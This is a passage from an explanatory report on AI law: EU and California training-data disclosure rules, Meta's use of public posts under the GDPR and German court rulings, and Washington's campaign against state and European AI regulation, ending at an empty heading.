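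The Office checks whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but not whether the provider used a particular work. The missing domain lists should therefore be a fairly easy case, because an official can see the gap by reading the summary. Chinese developers may be harder to deal with. The AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese company, MiniMax, and none from DeepSeek or Alibaba. The Commission can order a provider to withdraw a model from the EU market, but withdrawal has limited effect on an open model that people have already downloaded.

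### Does a European opt-out apply in Japan?

Copyright is territorial, so a company that trains in Japan makes its copies under Japanese law, which generally allows copying for data analysis and has no opt-out like Europe's. But under recital 106 of the AI Act, every provider that sells a model in the EU should have a policy that respects European opt-outs, wherever it trained the model. Otherwise, companies could gain an advantage in the European market by training under weaker copyright rules.

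Suppose a European photo agency opts its pictures out of data mining, and a company copies them in Japan to train a model that it then sells in Europe. Quintais, who takes this example from the law professor Alexander Peukert, doubts that a European court would have jurisdiction over the copying. If the court did, it would apply Japanese copyright law, and the agency would probably lose.

Quintais argues that the AI Act doesn't change this result. Breaking the Act can lead to administrative penalties, but he considers it unreasonable to penalise a company that has followed the copyright law that applies to its training. Recitals explain a law but cannot create duties. The binding text, Article 53, requires only a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which in his view does not apply to copying in Japan. He also rejects two attempts to connect the training to Europe:

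- **The location of the website.** Some scholars would apply the duty if the company scraped servers in the EU. But many websites keep copies on servers around the world to load faster, so nobody may know which one the crawler used. In an earlier case on trademarks, the Court of Justice refused to base jurisdiction on a server in an uncertain location.
- **The sale of the model.** Others say that training and selling are parts of one process. Quintais answers that copyright law treats copying a work and offering a finished model as separate acts.

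Quintais states that he worked independently, though Meta and Google supported the project of the think tank that published his paper.

The main reply is that recital 106 sets a condition for access to the European market and does not extend European copyright to Japan. Article 2, which is binding, applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. On this view, the company's copying remains lawful in Japan, but the EU can bar the resulting model from its market.

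EU law already does something similar with cosmetics. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that the ban on selling cosmetics tested on animals can cover tests outside the EU, if the company relies on them to show that its product is safe enough for the EU market. This suggests that legislators can make access to the EU market depend on what a company did abroad. But the cosmetics ban is in the binding part of the law, so the example doesn't answer Quintais's point about recitals.

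The wording of Article 53 makes the market-access reading slightly more convincing. It requires providers to identify and comply with opt-outs "expressed pursuant to" the Copyright Directive. A photo agency in Paris expresses its opt-out by putting the signal on its website, and the signal is the same whether the crawler runs in Paris or Tokyo. A company facing a large fine would still have good arguments against this reading. Advocate General Szpunar treated training abroad separately from whether training is lawful, so the Court may well not settle the matter in the Google case.

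Even if the market-access reading is right, the photo agency could complain to the AI Office about a breach of the AI Act but could not claim damages for it, because such a breach is not a copyright infringement. The Act may still have a practical effect, since it is simpler for a company to obey opt-outs everywhere than to run a separate crawler for each legal system.

### California's disclosure law

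California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) has a similar purpose but no rule on opt-outs. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) traces both California's and Europe's disclosure requirements partly to academics who wanted something like a nutrition label for AI data.

Since 1 January 2026, developers have had to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind any generative AI system they offer to Californians, if they released or substantially changed it since 2022. The law has no exemption for small companies or open models. As Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, it lists twelve items:

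1. the sources or owners of the datasets;
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose;
3. the number of data points, for which ranges and estimates are enough;
4. the types of data;
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent law protects any of the data, or all of it is in the public domain;
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets;
7. whether they include personal information;
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information;
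9. whether and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection continues;
11. when the developer first used the datasets;
12. whether it used synthetic data.

The law doesn't require a list of websites or works, or define how detailed each answer must be. OpenAI's statement covers its systems together and names broad groups of sources, such as public material, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data. It says collection began around 2018. xAI's statement is similarly general. An illustrator would learn even less from these statements than from a properly completed European summary.

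| | EU summary | AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models | Generative AI systems and services |
| Scraped websites | Top 10% of domains; fewer for small companies | Sources or owners, in general terms |
| Opt-outs | Must describe how it respected them | No question |
| Copyright | No separate question for all data | Must say whether the data includes protected material |
| Enforcement | AI Office, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | No penalty of its own; probably the state's unfair competition law |

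### xAI v. Bonta

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. It argues that AB 2013 compels speech in breach of the First Amendment, is unconstitutionally vague, and takes its trade secrets without compensation. Even a partial account of its sources, it says, could show competitors what data to collect.

On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, a test easier for a state to meet than strict scrutiny. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of xAI's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reports that he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would win, but that this was not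 enough for an injunction.

xAI appealed, and the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit heard the case on 18 November. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, so developers still have to comply. Its ruling will concern only whether to suspend the law for now.

The same court's 2024 decision in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, on content moderation reports, helps xAI. But the law in that case required companies to explain their views on contested subjects such as hate speech, while AB 2013 mostly requires facts about a product. California says these facts help people compare systems and judge their possible biases. *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), by the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, also supports disclosure, arguing that large technology companies otherwise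 control what the public knows about their systems.

California argues that general descriptions are enough and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to reveal. This argument makes the law easier to defend, but if the court accepts it, California will find it difficult to demand more useful disclosures later.

### A federal subpoena instead of a summary

The TRAIN Act, a bill that Senator Peter Welch first introduced in 2024, would help individual rightholders more directly. A copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained on her work could ask a federal court clerk for a subpoena requiring the developer to hand over records that identify her works in its training data. If the developer refused, courts would presume it had copied the works unless it proved otherwise.

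This would answer the illustrator's question about her drawings without making the developer publish its full list of sources. But someone who doesn't know which company used her work would have to send many subpoenas, and developers might receive thousands. Congress has not passed the bill, which will expire when the current Congress ends. Another proposal, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024, would have required developers to send the Copyright Office a detailed summary of the copyrighted works in their training data before releasing a system.

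## Training on personal data: Meta's use of public posts

Meta trains its AI models on what people post publicly on Facebook and Instagram. Adults in the EU can keep their posts out by filling in a form. Meta began using Americans' posts earlier but offers them no such form. Unlike the GDPR, American privacy laws mostly exempt information that people have made public.

### A pause of almost a year

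In September 2023 Meta said it had trained its new AI assistant partly on public posts. In March 2024 it told Ireland's data protection authority, its lead regulator in the EU, that it wanted to use Europeans' posts as well. Meta announced the plan on 10 June, with training to begin on 26 June. By then noyb, a privacy group based in Vienna, had filed complaints in eleven countries. The Irish authority also had concerns, and on 14 June it welcomed Meta's decision to pause the plan, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta's AI training model* reports. Meta also delayed the launch of its assistant in Europe.

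On 14 April 2025 Meta announced that training would start on 27 May. *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025) lists the measures that Ireland's Data Protection Commission had obtained in the meantime. Meta would notify every user, provide an easier objection form inside the apps, remove some identifying details from the data, and filter the model's output. Meta excluded private posts but not old public ones, as the Icelandic government's website, Ísland.is, warned in *Meta starts training its artificial intelligence using Europeans’ personal data* (2025). Like a copyright opt-out, an objection made after the start date affected only later training.

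### The three-step test

Meta did not ask Europeans for consent. It relied on another legal ground in the GDPR, *legitimate interests*, which has three conditions:

1. The company pursues an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real.
2. It needs the personal data for that purpose, and no less intrusive method would work as well.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh the company's interest.

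At Ireland's request, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, explained how the test applies to AI in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The opinion accepts that developing a chatbot can be a legitimate interest. The third step depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way, and mentioning the use in a privacy policy isn't enough to show that they could. Companies are more likely to pass the test if they add extra safeguards, such as an opt-out that requires no reasons or a waiting period between collecting the data and training on it. The opinion did not approve Meta's plan or any other, and left each case to the national authorities.

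The Higher Regional Court in Cologne was the first court to apply this to Meta's plan. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a German consumer organisation, asked it for an emergency injunction on 12 May 2025, and the court refused on 23 May, four days before training began. The judgment, which Verbraucherzentrale NRW published, covers only users' public posts, not their conversations with Meta's AI. Because these were emergency proceedings, Meta only had to show that the facts it relied on were more likely true than not.

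Meta easily met the first step, because commercial interests count and it had described a specific product, an assistant adapted to regional habits. On the second step, the consumer organisation suggested using anonymised or artificial data and argued that Meta had to justify every item it used. The judges saw no reliable alternative and thought an item-by-item test would make training impossible.

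The third step was a closer call. The court found that users could expect this use only for posts from 26 June 2024 onwards, the start date in Meta's original announcement. Hamburg's data protection commissioner, who gave his view at the hearing, preferred 27 May 2025. Most posts by long-standing users were older than either date. The court still allowed Meta to use them because users could object or make their posts private, and it considered six weeks long enough to decide. It also expected little harm because the posts were already public and a detail that appears only once is likely to get lost in a huge dataset.

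### The brother who never posted

These safeguards work badly for people who appear in someone else's posts. If a woman writes publicly on Facebook that her brother has cancer, only she can object on behalf of her account or make the post private. If a school posts his photograph, nobody can object, because Meta did not offer the objection form to institutions.

The GDPR also generally prohibits the use of data about health, religion, politics or sexuality. It exempts data that people have clearly made public about themselves, which covers the woman's own illnesses but not her brother's. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that the prohibition covers a whole dataset if it contains one sensitive item that cannot be separated from the rest when the data is collected.

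The Cologne judges accepted that Meta's dataset would contain such items, but decided that the prohibition would apply only once the brother asked for removal. They took this idea from a case about search engines. According to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they weren't entirely sure of it and would have considered asking the Court of Justice in full proceedings.

This is the weakest part of the judgment. A man can search for his own name, find a link and ask Google to remove it, but he can't see whether his sister's post is in a training dataset. The judges also acknowledged that data can be deleted from a model later only to a limited extent. They relied heavily on the EU's stated ambition to lead the world in trustworthy AI. That ambition is a reason to change the prohibition, but it hardly shows that the prohibition doesn't apply.

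### noyb's objections

noyb sent Meta a cease-and-desist letter on 14 May 2025. Its main demand was that Meta should ask for consent, and it argued that Meta would have enough data even if only a tenth of its European users agreed. This is a good argument under the second step. Obtaining consent is nearly impossible for a company that scrapes the whole web, but Meta can reach all its users through its apps and was already sending them notices about the training. Meta's reply is that it needs posts from many regions and groups to learn how Europeans speak, and people who volunteer may not be typical. Consent from account holders wouldn't help the brother either.

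noyb also doubts that users expected any of this. In a survey of 1,000 German users that it commissioned in 2025, only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. A survey by a campaigner deserves some caution, and not wanting something is different from not expecting it. But the figure does suggest that many people who never filled in the form had not made a deliberate choice.

A third objection is that Meta could not recall the open models it has released if a court later found the training illegal.

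### Later decisions

In August 2025 another German court, the Schleswig-Holstein Higher Regional Court (2025), rejected an emergency application by the Dutch foundation SOMI. It held that a consumer association with more than a month's notice of a practice can't wait until the practice begins before seeking an emergency order. The court therefore did not rule that the training was lawful. According to PPC Land's *German court confirms Meta AI training includes children's data despite protections*, the court confirmed that children's data gets into the dataset when adults post it. MLex's *Meta AI training breached GDPR rules but German court rejects block* (2025) reports SOMI's claim that the ruling showed Meta had broken the GDPR, but a decision about urgency is weak support for that claim.

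The Cologne decision is final on the injunction, but a court could reach a different result after a full trial, according to Mondaq's *Use of personal data for AI training does not violate DMA*. The Irish authority has not banned the training. It required Meta to report by October 2025 on how well the safeguards worked, and it reviewed LinkedIn's plans to train on members' data in much the same way, according to the Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025).

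### Does the model itself contain personal data?

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to every company that runs it, and people can ask for corrections and deletions. Otherwise, their rights are mostly limited to the training dataset.

Hamburg's authority argued in July 2024 that a language model stores no personal data, because it consists of numbers describing how fragments of words relate to one another. The EDPB disagreed five months later. In its view, information about people can be "absorbed" in the parameters, and it doesn't matter that nobody can read it there directly. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of obtaining a person's data from it, through a deliberate attack or an ordinary question, is insignificant. The likelihood must be insignificant for everyone in the training data, not just on average. For example, a model that reveals nothing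 about millions of people might still output one man's phone number because it appeared on hundreds of pages.

The board's approach seems better because it depends on what people can extract from a model. It is also harder to apply, because passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks the testers tried, and researchers keep finding new ones.

A technique called *differential privacy* can offer more than tests. During training, engineers limit how much any one person's data can change the model, and add random noise. For any result *R*, such as a model that reveals a certain address, the basic guarantee is:

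P(R, with her posts) ≤ e^ε × P(R, without her posts)

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 0.1, including her posts makes any result at most about 11% more likely, and at ε = 1, at most about 2.7 times as likely. But the noise makes the model less accurate. The guarantee also covers only the data the engineers count as hers, so it would not hide an illness that fifty friends had mentioned in their own posts.

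### Correcting and deleting

An error in a model's output can't be corrected like a wrong entry in a register, because a model has no entries. In 2025 noyb complained on behalf of a Norwegian man after ChatGPT generated a false story that he had murdered two of his children. The story included his real home town and the correct number of children. The model had put it together from probabilities, so there was no source document to correct.

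Companies have several ways to respond to such a request, and none is fully satisfactory:

| Method | What it achieves | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Filter the output | Stops the chatbot from printing certain information | The information may stay in the model, and a rephrased question may get round the filter |
| Delete the data from the training dataset | Keeps it out of future models | Does nothing to the present model |
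| "Unlearning", or further training to suppress the information | Makes the model less likely to produce it | Hard to verify; can damage related knowledge, and the information sometimes comes back |
| Retrain without the data | Removes its influence | Very expensive for one person's request |

At the Cologne hearing, Meta promised to use the second method, leaving the data out of future training runs, and the judges thought the information would then fade. That is plausible for a company that regularly replaces its models, but the method does not help with copies that other people have downloaded.

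The EDPB says that if a company trained a model illegally, authorities can order it to delete part or all of the dataset, or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. A company that can prove its model is anonymous has a strong defence, because the GDPR would then not apply to running the model, even if the training broke the law. Authorities could still fine the company for the training.

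### The proposal to change the GDPR

The Commission wants to settle part of this dispute through legislation. In November 2025 it proposed a package that it said would save businesses €5 billion by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). One part became the AI Omnibus, which is in force. The other, on data, would amend the GDPR and is still a proposal.

Under a new article, companies could use personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests. The Commission's version gave people an unconditional right to object. It also let companies leave sensitive data in a dataset if it got there despite efforts to avoid it and removing it would take disproportionate effort, but they would have to keep it out of the model's answers. Such a rule would give the Cologne court's result on sensitive data a much firmer basis.

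The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). They kept the article on AI, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they kept the GDPR's current definition of personal data, which the Commission had wanted to narrow. The Irish minister Helen McEntee said the deal maintained "high standards for data privacy", according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). noyb's *AI* (2026) called it "digital expropriation". Other campaigners speak of a blanket permission, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

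That description probably goes too far. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Daten-Omnibus* that developers often rely on legitimate interests already, and that the article would write a disputed practice into law. The balancing test would presumably remain, since the article refers to the existing legal ground, but regulators would find it harder to say that training fails the test as a matter of principle. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and its political groups were still far apart in October, so the text could change a good deal.

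### What an American can do

The United States has no general federal privacy law. About twenty states have their own general privacy laws, but these typically exclude information that a company reasonably believes people have lawfully made available to the public. California's law, one of the strictest, has the same exclusion. Since 2025, it has also stated that personal information can exist inside an AI system capable of outputting it, which answers the question of whether models can contain personal data more directly than the GDPR does. But because of the exclusion, this provision is of little use to Californians whose public posts Meta has used.

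The Federal Trade Commission has repeatedly made companies delete models as well as data:

| Company | Year | What the FTC objected to |
|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, a photo app | 2021 | It misled users about facial recognition and about deleting their photos, and used some of their photos to develop the technology |
| WW, formerly Weight Watchers | 2022 | Its app for children collected their data without proper parental consent |
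| Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain | 2023 | Its facial recognition system wrongly identified customers as shoplifters |

Deletion is a harsher penalty than a small fine because the company loses what it gained from the data. But all three companies settled, so the orders don't show how a court would treat a company that fought the case. None of the cases concerned public posts by adults. The FTC has to find an unfair or deceptive practice, and training on public posts is not automatically unfair or deceptive.

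An American user's best argument is that she never agreed to AI training when she shared her old posts, such as holiday photographs from 2010. In February 2024 the FTC warned companies that quietly rewriting their privacy policies to allow such training could be unfair or deceptive. Meta would probably answer that its terms have long allowed it to use posts to improve its products. The user can complain to the FTC, but she can't sue under the FTC Act herself.

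Other laws help users only in special cases. Illinois lets people sue a company that scans their faces without written consent, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle such a case in 2021. The Illinois law does not cover ordinary photographs unless a company extracts measurements of a face from them. Copyright claims are also weak, because users give Meta a broad licence when they post.

An American can delete her public posts or restrict who sees them before Meta next collects data. If she leaves up a public photograph of her sister, who lives in Cologne, the sister can't exclude it from training by submitting Meta's objection form, which covers only the sister's own account.

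## Washington's campaign against state and European rules

Congress has passed few laws on AI, so American rules on deepfakes, training data and the marking of AI-generated content come mostly from the states. Since 2025 the Trump administration has tried to stop states from making such rules. It has also attacked Europe's rules for online platforms, which it calls censorship of Americans, and has written its own rule about the political slant of chatbots.

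### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The ban would have prevented California from enforcing its rules on marking AI-generated content and on training data until 2035. It exempted laws that treat AI like any other technology and laws with criminal penalties, so Minnesota could have continued to prosecute people for election deepfakes.

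In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the ban to federal broadband money. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices, negotiated a five-year version with him. That version exempted laws on child safety and people's likenesses, as long as they did not unduly burden AI. Blackburn soon abandoned the deal, and on 1 July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. Even Cruz voted to remove it, so the count exaggerates the opposition to preemption.

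Supporters of a pause on state AI laws tried again to pass it through the annual defence bill in December, but the compromise text left it out despite a late push from the White House, according to Roll Call's *With executive order, Trump moves to undo state AI laws* (2025). The administration then issued an executive order instead of waiting for Congress, according to McGuireWoods Consulting's *Executive Order Targets State AI Regulation Through Federal Preemption* (2026).

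### The December 2025 order

President Trump signed the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) on 11 December. It gave federal officials six tasks:

- The Attorney General had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department had to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. These include laws that make models "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that compel disclosures in breach of the Constitution.
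- States on the list would lose access to part of a federal broadband programme, and agencies would consider similar conditions for other grants.
- The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that overrides conflicting state laws.
- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had to explain when its ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws about AI output.
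- Two White House advisers had to draft legislation for Congress.

Disclosure laws are the content laws most exposed to Washington's campaign. California's AB 2013, which covers training data, fits the description closely, since xAI already argues in court that the law violates the First Amendment. California's Transparency Act could also end up on the list, because it makes companies put information into every picture.

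The order exempts child safety, data centres and the states' own use of AI only from the legislation it told advisers to draft, so the task force may still sue over a child safety law. David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, said at the signing that the administration would not push back on such laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Executive Order to Combat State AI Regulation*. Neither the exemptions nor Sacks' assurance covers laws on election deepfakes.

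### A year of missed deadlines

The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department and the FTC missed their 11 March deadline. The Commerce Department had still not published its list in June, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

The delay also held up the FCC, whose 90 days start only when the list appears. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, had said he would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes", FedScoop reported. Attorneys general from 23 states and territories told the FCC that their AI laws have nothing to do with the telecommunications networks the agency regulates (Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*). They seem to have the better argument, because Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio,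 and a list of the books in a training dataset is not such a communication.

The federal government has also been slow to act on its threat to withhold money. About $21 billion remained in the broadband programme in September 2026. The agency in charge said it would spend some of it on homes and businesses that still lacked service, but would not immediately issue further guidance on "non-deployment" funds, the part the order targets, according to *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* (Neenan, 2026).

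In a policy statement proposed in July, the FTC (2026) argues that a company deceives consumers if it secretly steers its AI towards ideological goals, and that federal law overrides a state law that forces a company to do so. The FTC's example is Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, but Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI* (2026) notes that the state has since revised that law. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), unintended errors in a model's output do not count as deception, but overstating the model's accuracy could.

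This theory hardly applies to the content laws, because a hidden mark does not change the visible picture and a notice that AI made a picture is true. The EFF (2026) doubts that the theory works even against Colorado, because the FTC cannot displace state laws that Congress has left alone. The privacy group EPIC makes the same objection to the whole campaign, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

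The order may still have discouraged some legislators. Brennen found that 29 states had passed AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggests that federal pressure may be one reason. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota normally meet only in odd-numbered years, which could account for up to four states of that drop. State legislators also introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to AP's *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging*. California, the state with the most to lose, tightened its Transparency Act in September 2026.

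### Minnesota's nudifier ban

Private parties have sued over several state content laws, including California's and Minnesota's election deepfake laws and AB 2013. The Justice Department has apparently not brought such a case, but it has supported companies that did. In April 2026 it asked to join xAI's lawsuit against Colorado over an AI law that addresses discrimination rather than content. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) describes this as the department's first intervention against a state AI law. In August the department filed a statement in xAI's lawsuit over a Minnesota law that does regulate content.

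Since 1 August 2026 Minnesota has prohibited companies that control a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" pictures of identifiable people, with a penalty of up to $500,000. According to xAI's complaint, a company is liable whenever a user makes such a picture, even if the company tried to prevent it. The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* reports that xAI also objects to the lack of an exception for consent, because the state could punish the company for letting a user undress a picture of himself.

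The Justice Department took no position on whether the judge should suspend Minnesota's law. It said it shared the state's aim but argued that the law goes much further than federal law. Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) quotes the department's example of an AI-generated "shirtless man in a swimming pool", which Minnesota's definition of an intimate part could cover. The department also cited the December order and warned that excessive state measures could harm national security.

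The example is a fair criticism of the drafting. The department's other argument, that federal law already covers the same conduct, is only partly true. The TAKE IT DOWN Act covers publication, but for fakes of adults it does not regulate the software used to make them. Minnesota's lawyer told the court that penalties after publication come too late, because somebody first has to see the image, report it and find the person who made it.

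Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law in September. He found that xAI had waited too long to ask and that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" (quoted in Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026).

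The European ban on nudifiers is less open to these objections because it exempts general-purpose tools that have adequate safeguards, as well as pictures made with explicit consent. Minnesota could adopt both exemptions, and xAI's own lawyer suggested in court that the state focus on consent and protect platforms that act in good faith.

### The framework and the Great American AI Act

In March 2026, the White House sent Congress its legislative framework, which asked lawmakers to stop states from regulating the development of AI and from penalising developers for what other people do with their models. States could keep general laws against fraud and laws that protect consumers and children. The White House also proposed a federal right against unauthorised AI replicas of a person's voice or likeness, with exceptions for parody and news.

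These principles conflict when applied to nudifiers. A ban like Minnesota's protects children, but it also holds a developer liable for what its users do. The framework does not establish which principle would prevail, so Congress would have to decide.

In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks. In return, it would bar states for three years from passing or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models," according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

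AB 2013 would probably be the main content law blocked, because it requires developers to disclose what went into a model. The outcome for the Transparency Act is less clear. It applies to finished image generators, but a company could argue that building a watermark into a model is part of developing it. Laws against publishing deepfakes would probably remain in force because they concern what people do with AI.

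| Federal measure | Status | State content laws it could reach | State content laws it would spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 | Marking, training-data disclosure, civil laws on deepfakes | Laws with criminal penalties |
| December 2025 order | In force, partly carried out | Mainly disclosure laws | Child safety laws, but only by a spoken promise |
| FTC policy statement | Proposed in July 2026 | Laws that change truthful answers | Marking and labelling, probably |
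| White House framework | Recommendation to Congress | Rules on development; developers' liability for users | Laws on fraud, consumers and children |
| Great American AI Act | Draft of June 2026 | Training-data disclosure, possibly marking | Laws on publishing deepfakes, probably |

A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), and AP reported "withering criticism" of it from leading members of both parties.

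Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. The June draft had a Democratic co-author, so some Democrats evidently accept preemption in exchange for real federal duties. Trump can veto any bill he considers too strict, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The December order stays in force unless he withdraws it or a court blocks it.

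### Washington's own content rule

In July 2025 Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two principles for large language models that federal agencies buy. A model must be "truth-seeking", which includes being historically accurate and indicating uncertainty. It must also be ideologically neutral, so developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

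The order singles out diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that distorts AI. One of its examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and the Founding Fathers. The complaint about accuracy had a basis in fact, because Google's Gemini had produced such pictures in February 2024. Google apologised and temporarily switched the feature off.

The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, on the same day as the order against state laws. The guidance requires agencies to write both principles into their contracts for language models. They must at least ask the vendor for its acceptable use policy, a description of the model, instructions for users and a way to report biased answers. They can ask for more, such as bias test results, but should avoid demanding sensitive technical data such as the model's weights. A vendor that breaks its contract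 and does not fix the problem can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its system.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act applies much more widely than the American order, which covers only companies that want to sell to the government. Trump wrote in the order that the government should hesitate to regulate AI models in the private market. The order requires neutrality but names one side's ideas as the problem, whereas Article 50 applies regardless of the opinions expressed. A deepfake needs the same label whether it flatters a politician or attacks her, and a chatbot has to disclose that it is a machine regardless of what its answers say about diversity policies.

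The Digital Services Act is a closer match than Article 50. It makes the largest platforms assess risks to "civic discourse", a term vague enough that a regulator could use it to press them about lawful opinions. Both governments therefore have a rule that officials could abuse to favour their own politics, although the European rule affects far more speech and the American one is more openly partisan.

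The order is fairly safe from constitutional challenge as long as it covers only what the government buys. An agency can choose a chatbot for its own staff much as it chooses a textbook. But in 2013 the Supreme Court held that the government may not use funding to control what recipients say outside the funded programme. A developer that sells the same model to agencies and the public could invoke that ruling if an agency tried to dictate the public version's answers. The developer could also avoid the problem by giving the model separate instructions for government customers.

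The FTC's proposed statement would extend a similar idea to the private market by treating hidden ideological steering as consumer deception. A company could comply by disclosing the steering. The EFF argues that disclosure does not help, because the FTC would still decide which answers are accurate enough to need no disclaimer. Judge Mendez struck down California's election deepfake law partly because it discriminated by viewpoint, and the same objection would apply if the FTC pursued only "woke" chatbots.

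### The claim that Europe censors Americans

In a July 2025 report, the Republican majority on the House Judiciary Committee called the Digital Services Act a threat to free speech in America. The argument is that large platforms usually apply one set of rules worldwide, so if a platform forbids something to satisfy the European Commission, Americans may lose posts that are lawful in the United States. The committee also criticised a Commission workshop exercise that treated the sentence "we need to take back our country" as illegal hate speech. The exercise paired the sentence with a picture that labelled a woman in a hijab a terrorist, which makes the example much less shocking than the sentence alone would suggest.

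The Commission replies that the Digital Services Act does not make any speech illegal and lets users appeal against removals. This is accurate, but it does not fully answer the worry about global effects. In 2019 the Court of Justice held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering Facebook to remove a defamatory post worldwide. Under the Act, authorities should limit the geographical reach of their orders to what is strictly necessary, which reduces the risk but does not remove it.

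The first fine under the Act was a poor example of censorship. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million on three grounds:

1. X sold blue check marks, which had once shown that it had verified an account, without meaningfully checking who was behind the account.
2. Its public archive of advertisements lacked important information and was hard to use.
3. It obstructed researchers who wanted access to public data.

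None of these concerned the removal of a post, and better access for researchers would give the public more information. Secretary of State Marco Rubio nevertheless called the fine an attack on the American people. The Commission's vice-president Henna Virkkunen answered that the Act has nothing to do with censorship. X appealed, with the support of the US Justice Department. The American complaint would better fit the Commission's separate case on how X handles illegal content and disinformation.

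### Visas and tariffs

On 23 December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from entering the United States, accusing them of pressing American platforms to censor. The best known was Thierry Breton, the former commissioner who oversaw the Digital Services Act. The other four run organisations that campaign against online hate or disinformation. One of them, Imran Ahmed, heads the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which weeks later published its estimate of how many sexualised images Grok had produced. Ahmed is a permanent resident of the United States, and a federal judge temporarily stopped the government from detaining him.

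The European Commission condemned the bans and said it would respond "swiftly and decisively" if necessary to defend its right to make its own rules. The bans contradict the administration's objection to governments putting pressure on people over lawful speech, because the four campaigners mostly did research, lobbied and published reports, which the First Amendment would protect in the United States.

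The trade threats came earlier and could affect much more money. In August 2025 the EU and the United States promised in a joint statement on trade to address "unjustified digital trade barriers". The Commission insisted that its digital laws were not part of the deal. Four days later Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies, and named SAP, Spotify, Mistral and six others as examples of firms that do well in the American market.

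In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the emergency powers law behind most of Trump's tariffs does not authorise tariffs. He can still use Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which allows retaliation against unreasonable foreign practices, but only after an investigation. The new Congress will probably end the House committee's campaign against the Digital Services Act, since Democrats will choose its chair. Smith expects closer ties with Europe. But the president still controls visas and trade investigations.

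### Did the pressure change European rules?

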